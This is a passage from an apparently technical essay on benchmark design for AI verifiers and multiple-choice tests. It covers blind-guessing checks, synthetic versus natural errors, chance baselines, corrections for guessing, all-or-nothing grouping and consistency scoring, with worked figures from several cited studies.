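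Haiku was right in 38.3% of the trials. It answered 1,419 questions correctly all eight times, compared with an average of 0.2 expected by chance. The filter kept 8,128 questions, and Haiku scored 20.4% on those blind.

But other models could still answer many of these remaining questions without seeing them. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0%. A model can score above 25% without recognising the right option. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% because it chose A 92% of the time and A was right for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov therefore subtracted the score that each model's preference for certain positions would produce by itself. Of 18 models that weren't used in the filtering, four still had a clear advantage: GPT-5.6 (26.5 points), Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.0), GPT-5.4 (10.5) and Sonnet 4.6 (8.1). The others were within about three points of zero.

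The filter did remove questions that nearly all models found easy to guess. In a sample of the rejected questions, 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% blind. But stronger models could still guess answers to the remaining questions, and designers can't test against future models.

Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. Sonnet's blind score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, so the options still contained information about the answer. Only a different format worked. The four-option questions in LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, have options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. These options mean nothing without the question, and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% blind.

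Whether a high blind score is a fault depends on what the benchmark should measure. One of the Ukrainian questions asks what children under 14 may do on their own. The right option is "Perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one has "various" in place of "minor". Someone who knows the wording of the Civil Code can choose correctly without seeing the question, which shows legal knowledge but not the ability to apply the law to a question. A high blind score is more clearly a fault when the answers are program outputs, because knowing about the world rarely helps to predict what an unseen program returns.

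Ovcharov's filter would need changes to work on yes-or-no items. These items have no options to shuffle, and chance is 50%, so a guesser gets at least five of eight trials right 36% of the time. A blind model that always answers "match" gets only the matches right, so the filter would throw out all the matches and keep all the mismatches. Measuring the blind model's TPR and TNR over the whole benchmark makes more sense. If they add up to about 100%, the model can't tell matches from mismatches, whichever answer it gives more often.

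### Do artificial errors behave like natural ones?

Even corrupted answers that are wrong and well disguised can differ from the mistakes a verifier is given in practice. In HALLMARK, a benchmark of false citations, detection rates were 87% to 94% for altered citations but 66% to 73% for false ones written by a model.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a much larger gap when they tried to train three small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. The models trained on worked solutions, 80% of which were entirely correct. The other 20% contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training rewarded the models for noticing and correcting the errors, but not for reproducing them.

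The inserted errors were realistic, at least in form. Wu and colleagues based them on mistakes that such models make in multiplication, such as forgetting to carry a digit. To check the resemblance, they took 100 real mistakes from each model and generated 10,000 artificial errors for the step where each one occurred. These included the exact mistake at least 95% of the time.

Wu and colleagues cut off a worked solution right after its first error and let the trained model continue. They compared inserted errors with natural ones, made by a version of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions. In Sudoku, Qwen detected 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma detected 83% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones. The smallest gap was Qwen's in multiplication, where it detected 100% of the inserted errors and 78% of the natural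 ones. In the same task, it corrected 99% of the inserted errors but only 40% of the natural ones.

Wu and colleagues think this happens because natural errors depend on the context. The inserted errors came at random points in the solution, whereas a model makes its own errors where the problem misleads it. The model may then accept the same wrong step when shown it again. When the trained models detected a mistake but failed to correct it, they almost always repeated it.

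This experiment shows how misleading a test can be if developers have trained on errors made in the same way. A test with only inserted errors would have given the Sudoku model a detection rate of 94%. But the experiment doesn't prove that artificial errors make bad tests. The models had trained on exactly these kinds of inserted error, while a model that has never seen a benchmark's corruptions can't have specialised in them. The task was also different, because the models had to interrupt their own work rather than judge whether a given answer was right. Wu and colleagues also didn't count false alarms on correct steps, so the results don't measure the TPR.

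The main argument for artificial errors is that natural ones take a lot of work to label. One part of FindTheFlaws consists of 319 medical questions with GPT-4's own answers, some right and some wrong. Two clinicians assessed each answer and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Recchia and colleagues marked 97 of the questions as unreliable because neither clinician arrived at the official answer.

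Artificial errors also let a designer control difficulty, as POPE does with its three ways of choosing absent objects, and measure detection separately for each type of error. Manoj and colleagues, for example, found that their combined checks caught every wrong unit but only 57% of misread digits and 55% of values taken from another material. They warn that the exact percentages depend on the mix of errors they chose and don't predict results for any real database. They are more confident that errors with plausible values are the hardest to catch. An audit of 112 real values that a language model had extracted from three physics papers was consistent with this. Thirty were defective, and simple checks missed nine of them, mostly correct numbers stored under a wrong but possible label.

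In general, corrupted answers seem good for comparing types of error, and probably for comparing models that have not trained on similar corruptions. The TNR they give seems a poor estimate of how many natural mistakes a model would catch.

### Checks before using the benchmark

A designer can look for most of these problems before testing any model in earnest:

- Confirm by computer that each corrupted answer is wrong, and discard changes within the tolerance. If that's impossible, have people review a random sample of each label, since in POPE most of the errors were among the "yes" labels. If 100 randomly chosen mismatches contain no wrong label, the true share is probably below 3%. Getting that limit down to 1% takes about 300.
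- Run several models blind, including the strongest available, and repeat this when stronger ones appear. With 1,000 evenly split items, the standard error of a coin-flip score is 1.6 points, so a blind score of 55% is a clear warning. Simple rules are a weaker check. In the Ukrainian exam, always choosing the longest option scored only 27.8%, although Haiku scored 38.3%.
- Treat correct and incorrect answers alike. If a language model rewrites a solution to insert an error, it should also rewrite the correct solutions without changing their content, so that its style doesn't reveal the label. Someone should read the results as well: when Wu and colleagues asked language models to write realistic errors, the models often announced that they were making a mistake.
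- Ask the model to name the error in some of the mismatches. In a later version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had models judge arguments about whether a program was correct. The best F1 score for the verdicts was 97.0%, but no model identified the actual flaw in more than 76.8% of the flawed arguments. (Human experts managed 59.6%, so part of the gap may come from different ways of describing a flaw.)
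- Include a few hundred natural mistakes, with labels checked by people, and report the TNR on them separately. If it is much lower than on the corrupted answers, the corruptions are too easy or the model has learned to recognise them.

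## Choosing the chance baseline and rescaling scores against it

Even on a benchmark with correct labels and well-disguised corruptions, a score means little without the score that guessing would have earned. That depends on the guesser. The following table compares three that never look at the items, for a match ratio of 0.7:

| Guesser | What it must know | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | That there are two possible answers | 50% |
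| Proportional guesser ("match" at random, 70% of the time) | The match ratio | 58% |
| Constant answerer (always "match") | Which label is more common | 70% |

The proportional guesser answers "match" with probability p, the match ratio, so its expected accuracy is p² + (1 − p)², which here is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A slight imbalance raises its accuracy very little. At a match ratio of 0.55, it scores 50.5%, while the constant answerer scores 55%.

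Proportional guessing is still useful for testing whether a model's answers are related to the labels. Suppose a model answers "match" on 70% of the items. If its answers were shuffled among the items at random, they would be right 58% of the time on average. A real score clearly above 58% indicates that the answers are related to the labels.

For most other purposes the constant answerer is the better comparison, because no strategy that ignores the items has a higher expected accuracy. The constant answerer's one piece of knowledge is also easy to come by. The designer may have published the match ratio, the prompt may contain a few labelled examples, or the model may have trained on similar data. (A blind baseline, which sees the proposed answers but not the task, can be higher still.)

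A model that reliably scores above 70% must be using the items, but one that scores below 70% may be using them too. The skilled model did, yet it scored lower than the constant answerer on the 200 program outputs.

### Seven times the baseline from a different guesser

When a question has more than two possible answers, the baselines can differ by a much larger factor. Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *CyberSOCEval*, tested language models on malware analysis. The model reads a log of what a malicious program did in a closed test environment, then picks the correct options from a list. Several options may be correct, and the model gets credit only for selecting all of them and no others. Deason and colleagues calculate the baseline for nine options in two ways:

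- The guesser draws a number from 1 to 9 at random and picks that many options. If K options are correct, it has a 1/9 chance of drawing K and then has to hit the right one of all possible sets of K options. Averaged over the questions, this gives 0.63%.
- The guesser always picks a single option. It can only succeed on the 236 of 608 questions that have one correct option, and there it succeeds one time in nine. This gives 4.3%.

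Guessing on each option separately gives another, lower baseline. Each question amounts to nine yes-or-no items with all-or-nothing scoring, so a guesser that flips a coin for each option gets all nine right on average once in 512 questions, or about 0.2% of the time.

The main text of *CyberSOCEval* compares the models' scores (about 23% to 34%) only with the 0.63% baseline. The choice of baseline makes little difference here because the scores are so far above all three. But a model that scored 4% would be either six times better than chance or slightly worse than chance, depending on the baseline.

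The second part of the benchmark has 588 questions about reports on cyberattacks, and the chance calculation uses six options per question. Deason and colleagues give a chance score of 1.7% for a guesser that picks a random number of options and 2.9% for one that always picks two, the most common number of correct options. A guesser that always picks one would score 5.7%, about twice the higher published figure. Fewer questions have one correct option (201) than two (256), but a random guess has a one in 6 chance of matching a single correct option and only a one in 15 chance of matching a correct pair.

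### Guessing from a list of common answers

Free-form questions have no list of options, but some answers may still be much more common than others. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects repeated sampling, in which a model gets k attempts at each problem and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. Coverage, the share of problems solved, rises with k. Yona and colleagues suspected that part of this rise occurs because a relatively small set of answers recurs in some benchmarks.

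One baseline ignores the question and guesses the most common answers in the training set, in order of frequency, one per attempt. On mathematical reasoning and factual knowledge, this list achieved higher coverage than repeated sampling from some models. For other models, k repeated samples achieved about the same coverage as a mixture of 10 samples from the model and k − 10 answers from the list.

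With k = 100, for example, the mixture takes 10 answers from the model and 90 from the list. If the model's own 100 samples solve no more problems than this mixture, its last 90 samples added no more than a list compiled without reading the questions. Those samples may still contain some real reasoning, but the rise in coverage isn't evidence of it. Comparing the model with a baseline that picks uniformly from all possible answers would not have shown this, because that baseline would almost never pick the right one.

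The list is the free-form counterpart of the constant answerer, since both use only the frequency of the answers. (For yes-or-no items, coverage is useless as a measure. Two attempts, one "match" and one "mismatch", solve everything.)

### The correction for guessing

A baseline also makes it possible to correct a score for luck. Suppose a model knows the right answer to a share k of the items and flips a coin on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

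accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

and solving for k gives

k = 2 × accuracy − 1

If the model gives R right and W wrong answers to N items, its accuracy is R/N. Since R + W = N, the formula becomes

k = (R − W)/N

or right minus wrong answers, divided by the total. A model with 150 right and 50 wrong answers has a k of 50%. According to this account, it knew 100 answers, flipped a coin for the other 100 and was lucky half the time. The 50 wrong answers indicate how many of the right ones were luck, so subtracting them leaves the 100 that it knew.

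Schools used this correction long before language models existed. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces the "right minus wrong" rule for true-or-false questions to a 1920 article by McCall, and the general rule for n options, R − W/(n − 1), to Holzinger in 1924. Here R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. With five options, a guesser gives on average four wrong answers for every right one, so the rule subtracts a quarter of a point for each wrong answer.

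Kanzow and colleagues found 21 scoring rules in 258 sources, some of which deduct as many as three points for a mistake. Holzinger's rule is the only one under which the relation between knowledge and expected score doesn't depend on the number of options. The researchers still recommend simply giving one point per right answer, partly because penalties make the result depend on an examinee's willingness to take risks.

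Much of the debate in test theory is about people who leave questions blank. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, derived suitable test-taking strategies for six scoring procedures. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, showed that under the usual correction for guessing, anyone who wants the highest expected score does at least as well by answering an item as by leaving it blank. Instructions that discourage guessing therefore disadvantage people who follow them despite having some idea of the answer. Budescu and Bar-Hillel prefer counting right answers, because this discourages omissions and is less sensitive to what test takers want and how well they judge their own uncertainty.

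If a model answers every item, the correction can't change its rank, because it only stretches and shifts the scale. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, confirmed this by comparing counting right answers, Holzinger's rule and right minus wrong on simulated five-option exams. The same candidates passed under all three rules once the pass marks corresponded to the same k. With a pass mark of 60% for every rule, however, a candidate needed a k of 50% when counting right answers, 60% under Holzinger's rule and 75% under right minus wrong.

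The correction is more useful for comparing tests on which guessing earns different scores. For any chance baseline, the same argument gives the general form:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Rescaling turns a chance-level score into 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. The rescaled score depends on which guesser sets the baseline. On the benchmark with a match ratio of 0.7, an accuracy of 80% becomes 60% with a coin flip as the baseline, 52% with proportional guessing and 33% with the constant answerer.

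### When k is not the share known

Pink and colleagues warn against reading k as the share of answers that the model knows, even for their own simulation, where k is a parameter of the model and not an observed percentage of knowledge.

One problem is partial knowledge. A model can reach 75% accuracy by knowing half of the answers and flipping a coin for the others, or by having some idea about every item and choosing correctly three times out of four. The formula gives a k of 50% in both cases, although in the second case the model knows no answer for certain. According to Kanzow and colleagues, the main criticism of "right minus wrong" is that it only allows for complete knowledge and blind guessing.

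A second run can help tell the two cases apart. If both models make new guesses each time, the half-knowing model will correct half of its earlier mistakes, and the partly informed one will correct three quarters. A model that repeats nearly all of its mistakes fits neither case.

Answer bias can distort k much more. For example, a model might know 20% of the answers for each label on a benchmark with a match ratio of 0.7. If it answers "match" whenever it doesn't know, its accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, and the coin-flip formula gives a k of 52%. If it answers "mismatch" instead, its accuracy is 44% and k is −12%. At a match ratio of one half, the model scores 60% with either bias, and the formula gives the correct 20%. This is another good reason to use an even match ratio.

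This protection fails if the model can identify one label more often than the other. Suppose it can identify 40 of 100 matches without guessing but none of 100 mismatches, again 20% of the items. Answering "match" to all the others gives 100 right answers out of 200 and a k of 0, while answering "mismatch" gives 140 and a k of 40%.

Kanzow and colleagues list a scoring formula, published by Cronbach in 1942, that allows for answer bias. It deducts 62/38 of a point for calling a true statement false and 38/62 for calling a false one true. Someone who guesses "true" 62% of the time then averages zero points on either kind of statement. On a true statement, the expected score is 0.62 − 0.38 × 62/38 = 0. But the formula suits only guessers with exactly this bias, and language models differ in their biases. Kanzow and colleagues reject the unequal deductions because recognising true statements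 and recognising false ones are probably equally important in many exams.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem with option positions. In *MUSEBENCH*, Fan, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked models about artistic choices in films, games and other works. The 28 models analyzed chose option A in 30.9% of their answers, but it was correct only 15.9% of the time. *MUSEBENCH* rescales the score on each single-answer question by that question's chance level, 1/K for K options, because the number of options varies from four to eight.

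A preference for one position doesn't by itself make the 1/K baseline wrong. If the correct answer is equally often in each position, always choosing A is still right 1/K of the time. The baseline fails when the correct answers are also unevenly spread across positions, as in the Ukrainian exam, where the model that nearly always chose A scored 29.2% blind instead of 25%. Shuffling the options spreads the correct answers about evenly across positions, just as an even match ratio balances the correct answers between yes and no.

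Guesses can also be better than random. In *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a multiple-choice benchmark on microeconomics, models frequently worked out the right answer from the options instead of solving the problem. This makes a correct guess more likely than 1/n, so the correction subtracts too little and k comes out too high. Tempting wrong options have the opposite effect.

A clearly negative value suggests that the model is neither knowing nor guessing, because the share of answers it knows can't be below zero. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had models produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. They rescaled the agreement between the two steps by the chance level of each test. Most values were well above zero, but Mistral Large scored −0.44 when judging its own deliberately invalid examples,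 whereas coin flips would have scored near zero.

### Testing the correction with a simple program

A designer can check the assumed chance level by running a simple method and rescaling its score. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on sensor data from industrial robots, includes such a check. It mixes several answer formats, so an average of raw scores would be hard to interpret: half marks are no better than chance on true-or-false statements but well above chance on four-option questions. Its designers therefore rescale every answer by the chance level of its format:

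- For a set of four true-or-false statements, which earns a quarter of a point for each correct judgment, the chance level is 1/2.
- For a question with k options and one correct answer, it is 1/k.
- For putting four things in order, it is 1/4, because a random order puts one of the four in the right place on average.
- For numbers, the designers chose the tolerance to make it 1/4. An answer earns a full point within a margin m of the true value and half a point within 2m, where m is one twelfth of the signal's usual range. A uniform guess has a chance of 1/6 for each, and 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/4.

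The chance level of 1/2 would be too low if most statements were true. In the 3,000-question version on which the designers tested language models, each statement is true between 43.4% and 50.3% of the time, so always giving the same answer gains little over chance.

The chance levels can be checked with a simple method that guesses at random on the option and ranking questions and uses linear regression on the numerical ones. If the chance levels are right, its rescaled score should be close to zero. It scored 4.3% on questions about a machine's current state, −0.2% on the effects of events and 6.2% on what would have happened under other circumstances. Four of the six language models scored below 4.3% on the current-state questions, including GPT-5.1, whose score of 3.2% is slightly above zero but lower than the simple method's.

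Scores on some types of question were also further from zero than the 6.2% average. The simple method scored 37.2% on questions that ask for the future course of a signal, and −17.8% on another type. The chance level for numbers is based on guesses spread evenly over the signal's whole range, but a robot's movements are fairly smooth, so a guess that continues the recent trend often falls within the margin. The score of 37.2% corresponds to a raw score of about 53%, more than twice the assumed chance level of 25%.

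If a method as simple as linear regression earns half marks on these questions, a language model's rescaled score of 30% is not evidence of sophisticated reasoning. This holds even though regression looks at the signal and so arguably isn't guessing. The designers kept the margin so that results stayed comparable with earlier ones, and published the simple method's scores next to the models' scores. Anyone copying this check should run it separately for each type of question, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

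### Multiplying the chances for each part of an answer

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules Australian doctors have to follow, such as who qualifies for a subsidised medicine. For each question, the model fills in a form with one or more fields, and the answer counts as correct only if every field is right. To find the chance level for a question, Epstein multiplies the guessing probabilities of its fields: 1/2 for a yes-or-no field, 1/N for a list of N options and 0 for numbers and free text. A form with two yes-or-no fields and a list of four options has a chance level of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16.

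The product is correct for a guesser that fills in each field independently and gives every option the same probability. A guesser that knew the more common answers could do better. A baseline of zero is probably also too low for some of the 103 numeric fields (out of 228 in total). Vaccination ages and the intervals between doses, for instance, have a limited range of plausible values, so guessing from a list of common ones, like the one in *Keep Guessing?*, would sometimes give the right answer.

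Epstein rescales the score on each question separately, then averages the results. A right answer earns one point. A wrong answer to a question with chance level c earns −c/(1 − c), which is 0 if guessing cannot succeed, −1/3 if c is 1/4 and −1 if c is 1/2. For a single yes-or-no field, this is again "right minus wrong".

Two models with the same raw accuracy can therefore get different rescaled scores on the same benchmark. Qwen 3.8 Flash and Mistral Small both answered 53.3% of the questions correctly, but their rescaled scores are 48.3% and 50.6%, because more of Qwen's mistakes were on questions that are easy to guess. GPT-6 Astra Pro's score stayed at 92.7% after rescaling, so its mistakes were on questions with a chance level of zero. The gap between Qwen and Mistral is too small to show which is better, since each raw score has a margin of error of about eight points.

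### Equal accuracy on two benchmarks

The difference can be much larger between benchmarks. Suppose a verifier scores 80% on both VerifyBench, where half of the responses are correct, and VerifyBench-Hard, where 29.1% are. Giving the same answer every time scores at most 50% on the first and 70.9% on the second. Rescaled against these baselines, the verifier's score is 60% on VerifyBench and (80 − 70.9)/(100 − 70.9), or 31%, on VerifyBench-Hard.

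The verifier may still be equally good on both benchmarks. If it accepts 80% of the correct responses and rejects 80% of the wrong ones, its accuracy is 80% at any match ratio. Its rescaled score is lower on VerifyBench-Hard only because the constant answerer does better there. If the baseline were a coin flip, the verifier's rescaled score would be 60% on both benchmarks, but a model that rejected every response on VerifyBench-Hard would score 42%. Balanced accuracy avoids both problems because every constant answerer gets 50% at any match ratio.

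## How many items a sample needs to limit lucky guessing

Rescaling corrects a score for luck on average, but it doesn't show which right answers were lucky. On a single item with balanced labels, a guesser is right half the time. That is far too often if passing one item decides something, such as whether developers trust a verifier.

All-or-nothing scoring makes lucky passes rarer by grouping several items into each sample. A model passes a sample only if it judges every item correctly, so it gets no credit for four right answers out of five.

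Suppose a sample has k items with independent labels, meaning that knowing some of the labels gives no information about the others. If a guesser ignores the items, each "match" it answers is right with probability p and each "mismatch" with probability 1 − p. Its chance of passing is the product of k such numbers, which is largest if it always gives the more common answer. The best guesser therefore passes with probability

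max(p, 1 − p)^k

The following table gives the smallest k that keeps this probability under 5% and under 1%, with the exact pass rate in brackets:

| Match ratio | Items needed for under 5% | Items needed for under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 (3.1%) | 7 (0.8%) |
| 0.6 | 6 (4.7%) | 10 (0.6%) |
| 0.7 | 9 (4.0%) | 13 (0.97%) |
| 0.8 | 14 (4.4%) | 21 (0.9%) |
| 0.9 | 29 (4.7%) | 44 (0.97%) |

A sample with a match ratio of 0.3 needs as many items as one with a ratio of 0.7, because only the share of the more common label matters. A small imbalance has little effect on the number needed. At a ratio of 0.55, the best guesser passes 5.03% of five-item samples, which hardly justifies adding a sixth item.

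A large imbalance reduces the number of samples a designer can make. In the example of 200 program outputs, 160 of them correct, a designer needs 14 items per sample to keep lucky passes under 5%. That gives only 14 samples, with four outputs left over. If the designer corrupts 60 of the correct outputs, five items per sample are enough, and the same 200 outputs make 40 samples.

### What strict scoring costs a good model

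Long samples are also hard for good models to pass. A model that judges 90% of items correctly, with independent errors, passes 0.9⁵ = 59% of five-item samples. With 14 items, it passes 23%.

Wrong labels also lower an accurate model's score. On POPE's unambiguous questions, a perfect judge would agree with about 94% of the original labels. If the wrong labels were distributed at random, this judge would score only 0.94⁶, or about 69%, under all-or-nothing scoring of the six questions about each photograph.

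A designer can make up for some of this by allowing a mistake or two. The table compares several pass marks for balanced labels and independent errors:

| Pass mark | Coin flip | Right on 70% of items | Right on 90% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 59% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.8% | 8% | 48% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 35% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 15% | 74% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 38% | 93% |

A pass mark of nine out of ten is better than five out of five because the coin flipper passes less often and the good model passes more often, though each sample needs twice as many items. With a pass mark of eight out of ten, 56 of the 1,024 possible series of coin flips pass, or 5.5%.

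Balanced labels matter more when the pass mark is lenient. The 70% column also applies to a model that always gives the same answer on a benchmark with a match ratio of 0.7. This model passes 38% of ten-item samples if eight right answers are enough, compared with 3% if all ten must be right.

### Guessers that know the quota

The formula for the best guesser does not hold if each sample contains a fixed number of mismatches. Suppose exactly three of six items are mismatches, and a guesser knows this and sees all six together. There are 20 ways to choose the three, so a random choice passes one time in 20 rather than one in 64.

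More generally, if m of the k items are mismatches, the guesser has to pick the correct combination out of C(k, m). With three mismatches among seven items, it passes one time in 35, and with four among nine, one time in 126. Reducing the chance of a lucky pass below 5% therefore takes seven items, and reducing it below 1% takes nine, two more in each case than with independent labels.

Knowing the quota helps a guesser more when the pass mark is lenient. In VeRA's check of a judge model, two of the five answers are right, and the judge passes with at least four correct verdicts. Flipping a coin for each answer would pass 19% of the time. A guesser that knew the quota could accept one answer at random and reject the other four, which would pass 40% of the time because two of the five answers are right. Accepting two answers at random would pass only 10% of the time, because the guesser would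 have to pick both right answers. Picking only one of them would give three correct verdicts.

Fixing only the overall number of mismatches avoids nearly all of this. With 100 mismatches among 200 shuffled outputs, a guesser that knows the totals passes a given sample of five at most 3.16% of the time, compared with 3.13% when labels are independent.

### A match and a mismatch that look the same

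A designer can also limit lucky guessing by showing the same program twice, once with its real output, "xxxxaa", and once with the wrong output, "xxxx", and giving credit only if the model judges both correctly. A model that can't tell the two apart passes the pair at most a quarter of the time, no matter how often it answers yes.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves this bound as part of a general theory of what tests can reveal. In Mahran's version, an evaluator sends a model two inputs that look different to the evaluator but the same to the model. The model has to reply to each with something that the evaluator can't distinguish from the input. The proof carries over to yes-or-no items because in both cases no reply is acceptable for both inputs:

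1. The model can't tell the two items apart, so it answers both with the same probabilities. Let a be the probability of the answer that is right for the match, and b the probability of the answer that is right for the mismatch.
2. No answer is right for both, so a + b is at most 1. (It is less than 1 if the model sometimes gives an unusable answer.)
3. If the model answers the two items independently, it gets both right with probability ab, which is at most a(1 − a).
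4. This product is largest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

A model that guesses reaches the limit only if it is equally likely to answer "match" or "no match" on each item. A model that guesses "match" 90% of the time passes 9% of the pairs, and one that always gives the same answer passes none. If the designer instead drew two items independently from a benchmark with a match ratio of 0.9, a model that always answers "match" would pass 81% of the time.

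Mahran also shows that if the evaluator presents each input m times and the model guesses afresh each time, the model gets all the answers right with probability at most 1/4^m. For three presentations, this limit is one in 64. The limit is the same for a sample with three different pairs if the model can't tell apart the two items in any pair.

The bound holds only if the model answers each item separately. If it is given both outputs together and can infer that exactly one is correct, a single guess determines both answers, so the model passes half the time. The bound also assumes that the model cannot tell the items apart in any way, including by an odd-looking corruption or the wording of the question.

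### VisFactor's groups of four, five and eight

The vision benchmark VisFactor, introduced in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), groups its items in several of these ways. It uses 20 visual tests from a collection that psychologists use with people. In the original formats, random guessing would have scored 22.5% on average. Regrouping the items cut this average to 2.9%, and to at most 6.25% on any single test.

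Huang and colleagues group the 400 yes-or-no items in the Hidden Patterns Test into 80 sets of five and give credit only when all five answers are right, so a coin flipper passes a set 3.1% of the time. In the Card Rotations Test, a model has to get eight judgments about the same card right, which lowers the chance to 0.4%. For seven tests with five options per question, they ask a separate yes-or-no question about each option and require all five answers to be right.

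In the October 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) has the highest score of 39 models, 55.9%, compared with 78.8% for humans. Models have improved quickly, from 30.2% for GPT-5.1 (November 2025), so newer ones may well do better.

These scores are far above 2.9%, but that baseline assumes a separate coin flip for every yes-or-no item. For some of the tests, a guesser that never looks at the images can do much better:

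| How the test groups its items | Published chance level | A better guessing strategy | Its pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate question about each of five options, one of them right | 3.1% | Answer "yes" to each with probability 1/5 | 8.2% |
| Four statements about whether two figures match | 6.25% | Choose "same" or "different" once and answer all four accordingly | 50% |
| A question about a route on a map, asked in both directions | 1% | Name the same building both times | 10% |

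In most of the five-option tests, only one option is right. Always answering "no" is then correct for 80% of the individual questions but never passes a sample, because each sample contains one "yes". Answering "yes" one time in five passes with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8.2%. (The Form Board Test is an exception, because between two and five of its five pieces can be right.)

The tests with four statements are a bigger problem. For each pair of figures, the model judges "A matches B", "A differs from B", "B matches A" and "B differs from A". Two of the statements are always true, so a model that says "yes" to everything can't pass. But the bound of one quarter doesn't apply, because the model can tell the statements apart by their wording. If it treats every pair as different and answers consistently, it passes every sample in which the figures differ. A model that chooses at random between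 "same" and "different" for each pair, and answers consistently, passes half of the samples on average.

GPT-4.1 passed 17 of the 32 samples in the Shape Memory Test, or 53%. That is more than eight times the published chance level of 6.25%, but about what a consistent guesser would get. GPT-4.1 was very consistent, giving the same answer to a statement and its opposite only 4.7% of the time. Its score may still reflect real skill, but exceeding the published chance level doesn't prove it.

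Three of VisFactor's 20 tests use this format, and setting their chance level at 50% would raise the benchmark's overall baseline from 2.9% to 9.5%. A better design would replace the reworded statements with a second pair of figures, so that the same statement is true of one pair and false of the other.

The four statements clearly expose models that give the same answer whatever the statement says. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gave the same answer to every statement and its opposite in all three tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 85% to 90% of cases.

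### Grouped and ungrouped scores

All-or-nothing scores can make weak models look alike. Models that judge 50%, 60% and 70% of independent items correctly would pass about 0.4%, 1.7% and 5.8% of eight-item samples. The Card Rotations Test has only 20 samples, so each of these models would probably pass at most two. Huang and colleagues therefore also published the share of individual items each model judged correctly. GPT-4.1 passed none of the samples and judged 49% of the items correctly, which is no better than chance.

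GPT-5.5 got 88.1% of the items right. With independent errors, it would have passed about 0.881⁸, or 36%, of the samples, but it passed 50%. Its mistakes may bunch together on difficult cards, leaving more cards without any mistake. With 20 samples, though, a result at least this high would happen about 15% of the time even if the errors were independent.

GPT-4.1's results on another test, Figure Classification, are stronger evidence of bunching. It sorted 68.8% of the figures correctly. If its answers were independent, it would get all eight figures in a sample right, and so pass, 5% of the time. It passed five of 28 samples, or 18%.

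This conversion also helps explain a result that puzzles Huang and colleagues. In the Identical Pictures Test, the easiest in VisFactor, most models score between 30% and 60%, far from both the chance level of 3.1% and the human score of 91.7%. Huang and colleagues call this the "middle score anomaly" and see it as a sign of a fundamental difference between human and artificial vision.

But each sample in this test consists of five judgments. Taking the fifth root of the pass rates gives the accuracy per judgment, if errors are independent and equally common for right and wrong options:

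| | Samples passed | Accuracy per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 3.1% | 50% |
| Lower end of the models' range | 30% | 79% |
| Upper end of the models' range | 60% | 90% |
| People | 91.7% | 98% |

On this reading, the models make about one mistake in every five to ten judgments, and people make about one in every 60. People are clearly better, but all-or-nothing scoring gives middling scores even to a model that is usually right. If the models' mistakes bunch together, their accuracy per judgment is somewhat lower than in the table. The separate TPR and TNR on this test would show whether anything is left to explain.

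Asking about each option separately may also make the task harder. Someone who picks one picture out of five only has to find the best fit, while a model that judges them one at a time has to decide for each whether a small difference counts.

### Asking the same question again

Some researchers repeat one question in different forms instead of bundling different items. *PertEval* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gave credit only if a model correctly answered both the original question and a heavily altered version. The alterations included rewording the question, reversing the order of the options and asking the model to judge each option instead of choosing among them. GPT-4's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, fell by 25.8 percentage points. The main cause was that models more often selected wrong options along with the right one.

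Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, use many more repetitions. They turn each five-option question into 26 variants by shuffling the options, replacing a wrong one with "none of the above", or offering only the right option and one wrong one. They then count a question as correct only if the model answers at least a given share of the variants correctly. On 1,273 medical exam questions, the results were as follows:

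| Share of variants that must be right | GPT-4o | MedLlama3 | BioMistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 85% | 74% | 38% |
| At least 50% | 91% | 75% | 61% |
| At least 80% | 84% | 49% | 33% |
| At least 90% | 79% | 34% | 22% |
| 100% | 73% | 18% | 11% |

The scores at the 50% level are higher than the original ones, probably because many of the variants have only two or three options. At the 100% level, MedLlama3, a small medical model, loses three quarters of its original score. GPT-4o loses 12 points, but some of that loss may come from occasional errors rather than missing knowledge. A model that knows an answer but has an independent 1% chance of error on each variant gets all 26 right only 77% of the time.

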